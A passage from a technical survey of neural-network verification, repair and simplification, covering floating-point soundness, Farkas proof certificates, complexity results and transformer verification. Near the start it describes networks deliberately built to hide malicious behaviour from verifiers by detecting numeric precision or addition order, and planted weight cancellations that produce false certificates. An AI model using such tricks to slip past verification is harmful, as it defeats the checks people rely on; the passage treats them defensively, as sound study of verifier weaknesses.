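In 2021, Zombori and colleagues hid malicious behaviour in a network so that numerical errors in a verifier's mixed-integer solver would conceal it, according to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025). Szász and colleagues repeated the attack on a range of verifiers. Three missed the hidden behaviour, five found it and two set-ups gave no result. Only verifiers that rely on an optimiser were vulnerable.

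Szász and colleagues then designed attacks that work even if the verifier makes no numerical error. To a digit classifier, they added neurons that detect the precision or the order of addition, much like the neuron with three weights above, and trigger hidden behaviour in some environments. One of these networks classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision. Another classified 0.11 per cent correctly when a graphics processor handled the images one at a time, and 98.11 per cent when it handled them in batches of ten.

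All ten verifier set-ups missed the hidden behaviour in the precision test and in the hardest of three networks that detect the order of addition, but they all found it in the easiest of the three. Exact arithmetic inside the verifier wouldn't have helped, because the network does behave correctly when computed with real numbers. The hardest network never showed the hidden behaviour in the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, but some other order of addition would trigger it.

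These networks were built to fool the verifier, and ordinary ones are much safer. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined three normally trained image classifiers with a formally verified tool that calculates in exact fractions. A search found no test image whose certificate rounding could invalidate at the usual distances. False certificates existed only for distances of about 0.000002 or less.

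Murray then added a million to the value of every neuron in one classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the cancellation left large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the tool still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were wrong, because a permitted change to the image altered its label.

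So a user can expect small rounding errors in a network they trained themselves, but has to consider deliberate cancellations as well if the network came from a stranger.

One way to close the gap is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the mathematical function. This is harder in theory, and current tools do it poorly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general-purpose program verifiers on 912 tasks. Without special models of the mathematical library, CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave no wrong answers but answered only 162 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

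Jia and Rinard suggest quantisation as another solution. If every exact result is a multiple of some known step, and the total error is less than half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result.

### A certificate that no violation exists

Isac and colleagues modified Marabou to write a proof that a simpler program can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier's calculations. The proof uses Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. If a list of inequalities has no solution, we can multiply each by some non-negative number and add them up so that the variables cancel and a false statement remains. The verifier needs an LP solver to find these multipliers, which serve as the certificate, but the checker only has to multiply and add.

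Take one neuron h = max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1, and suppose that a violation requires both 2h ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0.4. The linear relaxation allows h to reach 0.7 at x = 0.4, so the verifier has to split the problem. In the active case h equals x, and the two conditions become

2x ≥ 1
−x ≥ −0.4

Multiplying the first by 1 and the second by 2 and adding them gives 0 ≥ 0.2, which is false. The certificate for this case is the pair (1, 2). In the inactive case h can't be positive, which gives

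2h ≥ 1
−h ≥ 0

The same multipliers give 0 ≥ 1, which is also false. The complete proof consists of the split and the two pairs of multipliers.

For a larger network, the proof is a tree that branches at each split and has a list of multipliers at each end point, or leaf. The checker confirms that the tree starts from the original query, that each split covers both states of a ReLU, and that the multipliers at every leaf produce a contradiction.

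Isac and colleagues write the LP as equations, with lower and upper limits on each variable. At one leaf of their example, the multipliers combine five equations into

−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b = 0

where x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1 and b is at least 0. The left side can't exceed −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it can never equal zero.

Some deductions need a separate rule because a ReLU isn't linear and Farkas' lemma can't justify them. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, then so is the sum entering it. For this step, the proof identifies the rule used and includes multipliers for the limit of 5.

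Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, where Marabou reported no violation for 113 queries. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the check failed on 77 of them, spread over 16 queries. An exact solver, cvc5, then proved all 77 cases impossible in less than 20 seconds each, so Marabou's answers to those 16 queries were correct despite the errors in its proofs.

Writing the proofs added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than the original verification. But Isac and colleagues had to switch off the parts of Marabou that couldn't yet produce proofs, so the slowdown for the full tool may be greater. The proofs also don't cover preprocessing, in which Marabou simplifies the query before the search, so a bug there could go unnoticed.

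### Smaller proofs and better checkers

The proofs can become extremely large. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, work backwards from each contradiction and delete deductions that no contradiction uses. They also delete some that are used but unnecessary. For example, if the multipliers give 0 ≥ 2 and leaving out a deduction weakens this to 0 ≥ 1, the result is still a contradiction, so the deduction can be deleted.

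On ACAS Xu, the average proof shrank from about 302,000 lists of multipliers to 53,000, and checking time fell from 66 to 8 seconds, though verification took about 10% longer. The original method ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries. Deleting only the unused deductions eliminated these failures and raised the number of proved queries from 82 to 107.

Each list of multipliers can also be short. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that a set of linear constraints in d dimensions that cannot all hold has a certificate with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The certificate stores them as fractions, so a checker can use exact arithmetic.

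The checker could have bugs too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker that uses exact arithmetic and has a formally verified core. The checker doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks. *TorchLean* (2026) similarly treats fast outside verifiers as untrusted, and uses a small program in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to check the bounds and certificates they export.

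*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) instead produces proofs in a standard format that Carcara, an existing independent checker, can read. Carcara isn't formally verified, but it uses exact arithmetic and has far less code than the verifier.

The PICID tool also uses its proofs to narrow the search. The multipliers show which splits contributed to a contradiction. If a case fixes the states of twenty neurons but the contradiction depends on only two, the verifier can exclude that pair of states everywhere else in the search. On average, this made PICID 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou on queries without a violation.

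*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses such exclusions in later queries that narrow an earlier one, for example to part of the same region. A repair changes the weights, so the old exclusions may no longer be valid.

The table shows results for 180 ACAS Xu queries, each with a 90-minute limit. NeuralSAT is a faster verifier that produces less detailed proofs.

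| Verifier | "No violation" answers | Proofs that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, standard proof format | 82 | 82 |
| PICID | 95 | 94 |
| PICID on 16 cores | 110 | 98 |
| NeuralSAT | 135 | 58 |

NeuralSAT gave the most answers but had the fewest with a checked proof. It produced no proof for 55 of its answers, and the checker ran out of time or memory on another 22. The checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it too can make rounding errors.

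More than 99 per cent of the proofs across all of PICID's tests were valid. For one query about a control system, PICID wrongly reported that no violation existed. The proof had gaps at the steps that could have caused the error, so anyone who required a complete proof would have rejected the answer.

A valid certificate still concerns the real-number network. It would confirm that the neuron with three weights outputs 1, whatever the running network does.

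### Why repairs need a margin

Murray's ordinary networks were safe partly because most test images passed the robustness check with some margin. A minimal repair leaves no such margin, because an LP that minimises the weight change alters the weights only enough to satisfy the constraints. Its solution therefore lies on the boundary of the allowed set, and rounding can push it outside.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair of two inputs, for example, needed a weight change of b = 1.1333… to raise an output of −1.9 + 1.5b to the required −0.2. No binary or decimal format can store this number exactly. If the program keeps three decimals, b becomes 1.133 and the output is −0.2005, which is below the required value. Single precision makes the error far smaller but doesn't remove it. LP solvers also usually accept solutions that violate their constraints by a tiny amount.

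The remedy is to make the LP's constraint slightly stricter than the property. If the LP requires an output of at least −0.199, the solution is b = 1.134, which leaves a margin of 0.001 and increases the weight change by less than 0.001. A margin can increase the weight change much more when the smallest repair ends in a tie, as it did in the toy network.

How large the margin needs to be depends on the rounding error. When a program adds n products in single precision, the error is at most about

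n × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

whatever the order of addition. For 50 products with absolute values that add up to 100, this is about 0.0003. A margin between two outputs should exceed twice this amount, or 0.0006, plus an allowance for errors from earlier layers.

Murray carries such limits through the whole network, for every input in the region. Suppose that the lead of one score over another can change by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The label is then safe within a distance ε if

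lead > L × ε + limit on the rounding error

The calculation must also rule out overflow, where a value is too large for the format. The method takes milliseconds per input and, except on CIFAR-10, certifies nearly as many correctly classified inputs as a check that ignores rounding. It covers the robustness of fully connected networks, but a repair tool could use the same kind of limit to set its margin.

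Jia and Rinard warn against guessing the margin. Verifying a distance of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 guarantees nothing unless someone has shown that the errors are smaller than the difference.

Simplification can use a margin too. A tool that deletes always-inactive neurons can require each neuron's sum to stay below −0.001, for example, instead of below zero. If the rounding error is smaller than 0.001, the neuron also stays inactive when the network runs.

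### A checklist for accepting a changed network

The quick checks come first, so that most faulty networks fail before anyone spends hours on proofs.

1. Save the repaired or simplified network in the number format it will use in operation. Carry out all later steps on that file, because converting the weights afterwards can undo a repair.
2. Run the network on every known counterexample and every input that the repair was meant to correct. Use the intended hardware and software, and vary the number of inputs processed together.
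3. Search for new counterexamples with a falsifier that runs the same implementation.
4. Look for very large weights or constants that cancel each other, especially if someone else supplied the network. Finding none is only weak evidence of safety, since an attacker can spread a large factor over several layers.
5. Calculate a limit on the rounding error and choose a margin above it.
6. Verify every property over its whole region with this margin, including the properties that held before the change. Treat a timeout as a failure.
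7. Compare the network with the original. For a simplified network, prove the kind of equivalence that the application needs. For a repaired one, measure the drawdown and, where possible, prove that labels outside the repaired region haven't changed.
8. Obtain a proof for each "no violation" answer in the last two steps, check it with a separate program, and give any gaps to an exact solver. If the network is too large for this, run a second verifier that works differently. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than a checked proof, because both may ignore rounding in the same way.
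9. Record the versions of the hardware and software and, if possible, fix the order of addition. Libraries that always add in the same order exist, but *TAO* (2025) notes that they reduce performance. After any change to the hardware, software or number format, go back to step 1.

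## How the cost grows, and which networks are within reach

In the worst case, the time a complete verifier needs grows exponentially with the size of the network, so some timeouts will remain however fast computers become. Repair and minimisation (finding the smallest network that computes the same function) appear to be harder still. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the computation they require grows with their size, helps to explain why the fast repair methods solve only restricted versions of the repair problem.

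### Certificates for yes and no

A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time. Solving an LP is in P. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether some input violates a property, which complexity theorists call reachability, is in NP. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) uses an activation pattern and the violated inequality as the certificate. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and an LP determines whether an input with that pattern violates the property.

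Verification means answering the opposite question, whether every input satisfies the property. This problem is in co-NP, so a "no" answer always has a short certificate, but a "yes" answer may not. The evidence for a "yes" can be long, as in the previous section's proofs, which have thousands of leaves.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Reachability is NP-complete, while verification and equivalence are co-NP-complete. Most researchers believe no method can solve any of these problems in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

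They are hard because ReLUs can imitate logic. For x between 0 and 1, the expression

½ − max(0, x − ½) − max(0, ½ − x)

is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1, so a property can force each input to act as a truth value. If a, b and c are truth values and s = a + b + (1 − c), then

max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1)

is 1 when "a or b or not c" is true and 0 otherwise. A network can combine many such clauses, and an input with the right output then satisfies them all. Finding satisfying truth values is a classic NP-complete problem. The verification competition includes 100 networks built from random formulas. Ladner and colleagues explain that the correct answers are known in advance, so these networks can expose bugs in verifiers.

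Reachability is NP-hard even for simple networks. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Mojtaba Soltanalian that no complete verifier can run in polynomial time on average over random noise in the weights, unless a widely held conjecture is false.

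### Why repair is harder than verification

Verification checks whether a network's given weights meet a requirement for all inputs, whereas repair must determine whether any such weights exist. For example, suppose the model y = b − x, with adjustable weight b, must keep y between 0 and 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1. Each x has a b that works, such as b = x, but no single b works for all of them, because x = 0 requires b to be at most 0.5 and x = 1 requires it to be at least 1.

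The natural certificate for a repair is the list of new weights. Checking it takes a full verification, which is a co-NP-complete problem. Problems with this structure belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one above NP and co-NP. Wurm proves that repair is at this level if only a given number of weights may change and their new values come from a finite grid, such as the 256 values of an 8-bit format.

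Trying every candidate repair is impractical, even when the repair is small. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters. If each can take 256 values, there are about 5.8 trillion ways to choose two parameters and set their values, and each resulting network may need its own verification.

Repair can't be easier than verification, because verification is the special case of repair in which no weights may change. Wurm conjectures that repair is as hard as any problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but has proved this only for a related problem, the search for a backdoor trigger. In that problem, the task is to decide whether some patch makes the network give the attacker's label to every image that carries it. The patch's pixels correspond to the weights in repair, and both take values from a finite set.

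These are the known classes for ReLU networks:

| Question | Class | Complete for the class? |
|---|---|---|
| Does some input violate the property? | NP | proved |
| Does every input satisfy the property? | co-NP | proved |
| Do two networks compute the same function? | co-NP | proved |
| Is there a backdoor trigger with values from a finite set? | second level | proved |
| Is there a repair with weights from a finite grid? | second level | conjectured |
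| Is there a repair with continuous weights? | second level of a hierarchy over the real numbers | conjectured |
| Is this the smallest network for its function? | second level, if weights have limited length | open |

Checking equivalence is not fundamentally harder than verification, so the same tools can do both. Until 2026, the competition's format for properties couldn't express a property of two networks, so users had to join the networks into one first. The new version can express such properties, as well as those that involve running one network on two inputs, such as monotonicity.

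### Products of two unknowns

When the weights are continuous, the repair problem belongs to a hierarchy of complexity classes built on the real numbers. The first class, ∃ℝ, contains every problem that can be reduced to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP and is probably larger.

The difference comes from the products of unknown weights that appear when two layers change at once. Suppose an input of 1 passes through two neurons in sequence, with weights p and q and no ReLU. The output is pq. Requiring it to be 1 gives pq = 1, which describes a curve, and an LP can only handle linear constraints.

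Wurm's hardness proof uses only equations of the forms pq = 1 and p + q = r, but these are enough to build any polynomial. For example,

1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x)

so taking reciprocals and adding or subtracting produces x² + x, and from it x². Any product then follows from 2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y².

Such equations can have irrational solutions, and a list of weights is then no longer a short certificate. For example, if two consecutive layers share the same weight w, and the input 1 must give the output 2, then w² = 2 and the only solutions are √2 and −√2. This repair doesn't exist on a finite grid of fractions, so searching over continuous weights and rounding the result is a different problem from searching the grid.

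The network in Wurm's proof has only one permitted input, so a requirement on some input is the same as a requirement on every input. Correcting a network on a single input can therefore be this hard when several layers may change. But the proof requires some weights to appear in two places, as in convolutional layers, and Wurm leaves open whether the problem is as hard without such sharing.

Many verifiers can encode an ordinary query as a mixed-integer program. But if the weights are also variables, no such program of polynomial size can express the problem exactly unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

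### Finding the smallest network

A network is larger than necessary if a smaller network is equivalent to it. As in repair, the question is whether a network exists that meets a condition on all inputs, which puts minimisation at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The proof of this bound assumes that the smaller network's weights have a limited number of digits, and nobody knows whether the bound holds without that assumption.

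Simplification tools solve the easier problem of deciding whether a particular set of neurons can be removed. Wurm's 2024 paper shows that, for networks that may also contain neurons without a ReLU, this is exactly as hard as deciding whether two networks are equivalent. This can still take too long in practice. NNSimplify, for example, ran out of time on 519 ACAS Xu neurons.

A network with no removable neurons may also still be larger than necessary. The network

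y = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

computes y = x. Removing either hidden neuron changes the output for half of all inputs, and so does removing both, except that it then changes for nearly all of them. Yet a direct connection from input to output computes the same function with no hidden neurons. A simplifier that only deletes neurons will never find it, and merging doesn't help because both neurons switch.

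### Adding rounding to the question

These results assume exact arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) studies networks that round their numbers to a fixed-point or floating-point format. If the property consists of linear inequalities, reachability is still NP-complete. The certificate is even simpler, because it can be the violating input itself, which is checked by running the network on it with the same rounding and checking the output.

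Alsmann and colleagues show that quantisation makes verification much harder only when the property refers to individual bits and the number format is part of the input. Some readers had concluded from an earlier paper that quantisation alone was enough. A format with a million bits takes only seven digits to specify, so the numbers can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. For fixed-point formats, the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The same holds for floating-point formats if the length of the exponent is fixed. For general floating-point formats, the problem is at least this hard, but its exact complexity class is unknown.

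So for ordinary properties, accounting for rounding doesn't make verification a harder class of problem. Current software-level tools perform poorly because of their own limitations and the encodings they use, and their results could improve.

### What the LP methods give up

Linear programs (LPs) can be solved in polynomial time, but repair is at least as hard as verification, which is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, an LP of polynomial size must therefore miss some repairs.

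Repair has three sources of difficulty. Unknown weights multiply each other, neurons switch when the weights change, and a region contains infinitely many inputs. The LP methods deal with them as follows:

| Method | Multiplied weights | Switching neurons | Infinitely many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled network | changes one layer | a second copy keeps the original pattern | corners of every linear region |
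| APRNN | changes one layer's weights, and only biases after it | holds the pattern fixed | corners of the target region |
| PREPARED | changes one layer's weights, and only biases after it | replaces the lower limit of each ReLU with a line | bounds over the region |
| ProGrad | changes one layer's weights, and only biases after it | holds the pattern fixed | covers only listed inputs |

Changing the weights of only one layer rules out repairs that need matching changes in several layers. Keeping the activation pattern fixed rules out repairs that need a neuron to switch on or off. In a decoupled network, the repair can't move the linear regions. If the repair is specified only for a list of inputs, nothing is proved about the inputs between them.

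Tao and Thakur's PREPARED doesn't need lists, but its bounds can be too loose. If no weights may change, its LP only checks whether the bounds on the original network prove the property, as an incomplete verifier would.

If the LP has no solution, that rules out only repairs of the restricted kind. Ruling out other repairs requires an exact search. Cohen and Strichman's exact search ran for more than 25 hours on a network with 22 parameters.

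### How linear regions multiply

The computation needed to list linear regions also depends heavily on the number of inputs. In the first hidden layer, each neuron switches along a flat boundary, which is a point with one input, a line with two, and a plane with three.

Let R(n, d) be the largest number of regions that n boundaries can create with d inputs. A new boundary has one dimension fewer than the input space, so the existing boundaries cut it into at most R(n, d − 1) pieces. Each piece divides one old region in two. Therefore

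R(n + 1, d) = R(n, d) + R(n, d − 1)

and, starting from one region with no boundaries,

R(n, d) = 1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. The toy network has two neurons and two inputs, which gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, the number found at the start. A layer of 50 neurons can create many more:

| Inputs | Largest number of regions |
|---|---|
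| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 3 | 20,876 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | about 13.4 billion |
| 50 or more | 2⁵⁰, about 1.1 quadrillion |

With few inputs, the number of regions grows roughly like n to the power d, where n is the number of neurons in the layer and d is the number of inputs. Doubling the layer from 50 to 100 neurons roughly doubles the number of regions when there is one input, but multiplies it by 33 when there are five.

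Each later layer can cut every region again. For the six hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network, this gives an upper limit of about 10³⁸ regions. Trained networks usually have far fewer. Sotoudeh and Thakur's 100 lines from clean to foggy digits had 16,024 key points in total. Each region on a line has two ends, so a line crossed only about 80 regions on average. But a five-dimensional box divided that finely in every direction would contain 80⁵, or more than 3 billion, pieces. This explains why their method is limited to lines and two-dimensional slices.

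Verifiers don't need to list every linear region, because bounds can cover enormous numbers of regions at once. The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses networks with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, which can have up to about 2 × 10²⁹ linear regions. Each query covers a small box of inputs and has a 20-second limit. α,β-CROWN left 209 queries unanswered across the whole 2026 main track, so it must have answered at least 871 of the 1,080 in this benchmark.

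### What makes a network expensive to verify

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computation verification takes. Some networks in the competition have 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Its queries vary greatly in difficulty, with some allowing changes to a single pixel and others to all of them.

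The number of neurons that can switch within the region matters more. Relusplitter, a tool whose output serves as another competition benchmark, makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that fewer neurons keep a fixed state, while the function it computes stays the same. Simplifying a network can make verification faster, as it did for α,β-CROWN on REDNet's smaller networks.

Wider networks can also create more work for the verifier. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers that certified training had made easier to verify. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. The allowed change is measured in brightness levels out of 255.

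| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 level | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 level | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

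In the first pair, the wide network is more accurate, but the verifier proves it robust on fewer images. If the property held in every unanswered case, the wide network would be robust on 74.6 per cent of images and the standard one on 72.6 per cent. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier can't determine this in the time allowed.

The last pair in the CIFAR-10 rows shows that a larger region doesn't always mean more timeouts. Those networks were trained differently, and many of their images are either easy to refute or misclassified from the start.

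### What repair and simplification have achieved

The following examples come from experiments on different computers, so the times are only a rough guide.

| Network | Size | Task and method | Guarantee covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 22 parameters | repair, exact search over pairs of weights | full region | more than 25 h |
| ACAS Xu | 13,305 parameters | repair, decoupled network | ten two-dimensional slices | 21 s |
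| ACAS Xu | 13,305 parameters | repair, ProRepair | full region with five inputs | 1 to 21 s |
| ACAS Xu | 13,305 parameters | exact removal of neurons, NNSimplify | full region | up to 4 h per neuron |
| SqueezeNet | 727,626 parameters | repair, decoupled network | 752 points | 8 min for the best layer |
| BERT | 12 layers | repair, PREPARED | small boxes around 66 sentences | 16 min |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 1 billion parameters | gradient editing, ProGrad | 100 points | 9 min |
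| Qwen3-1.7B | about 1.7 billion parameters | gradient editing, ProGrad | 100 points | 28 min |

Guarantees for a whole operating region are still limited to small networks with few inputs. For larger networks, guarantees cover only small boxes in the input space, and for the largest, only listed points. ProGrad edited only the last layer of each language model, so we can't infer much from its running times about how long it would take to prove something about the whole model.

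### Transformers

Language models are transformers, networks that represent each word or part of a word as a list of numbers. A step called attention combines information from different positions in the text by multiplying values that each depend on the input. This creates products of unknowns even when every weight is known.

Suppose one value is 2x + 1 and another is x − 3. Their product is the curve 2x² − 5x − 3. For x from 1 to 3, the first value lies between 3 and 7 and the second between −2 and 0. Multiplying these bounds gives a range from −14 to 0, while the true range is −6.125 to 0. Verifiers use tighter bounds, but the error still tends to build up over the layers.

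Because of these products, a transformer has no linear regions to list, and fixing an activation pattern no longer turns a verification query into a linear program. Wurm notes that reachability is already ∃ℝ-hard for networks whose neurons apply a non-linear polynomial, such as a square.

The transformers in the competition's main image benchmark are tiny, with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. They classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team, which supplied them, deliberately kept them shallow and narrow. It also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values by an amount that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed amounts after training. Each query allows every colour value to change by one brightness level and has a time limit of 100 seconds.

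*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists this benchmark in the extended track, which was for tasks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include in the main track. By 2026, interest in verifying transformers had grown and the benchmark had moved to the main track, but it still used the same two networks. Another benchmark contains image generators, some built from transformers, but the generators have only five inputs.

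In the text benchmark safeNLP, the verifier checks only a small classifier, not the transformer that supplies its input. That transformer, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into numbers for the classifier to read. The benchmark has two such classifiers, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one for medical questions. Each sentence has several variants, some made by altering letters or words and others by having another language model rephrase it. The classifier must give the same label throughout the smallest box that contains all the variants. A new paraphrase can still fall outside the box, and the box can include sentences with a different meaning.

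### The missing property for language models

A verifier needs precise sets of inputs and acceptable outputs. One ACAS Xu requirement, for example, is that a distant, slow intruder should lead to "clear of conflict". For most of what people want from a language model, nobody knows how to write down either set.

One requirement might be that a model refuses every request for help with building a weapon. No known list of inequalities describes all such requests, and they can't be listed one by one, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. Harmful answers are also hard to specify, because whether an answer is harmful depends on the meaning of the whole text. A second network could classify the answers, but a proof would then show only that this network never classifies an answer as harmful, and its classifications can be wrong.

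Language models also produce an answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the next input. A property of a 200-token answer therefore depends on 200 runs of the network, with many possible continuations at each step. As with controllers, an early choice can determine whether a later failure is avoidable.

Narrower properties exist, such as the stable labels PREPARED proved for BERT and the limits ProGrad set on attributions. Tao and Thakur suggest that ideas from APRNN and PREPARED could extend ProGrad from listed inputs to whole regions. That would strengthen the guarantee, but someone would still have to express the desired behaviour as linear inequalities on gradients.

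Size is a separate obstacle. A language model with a billion parameters is about 13,000 times as large as the biggest transformer in the competition's image benchmark, and many in use are far larger.
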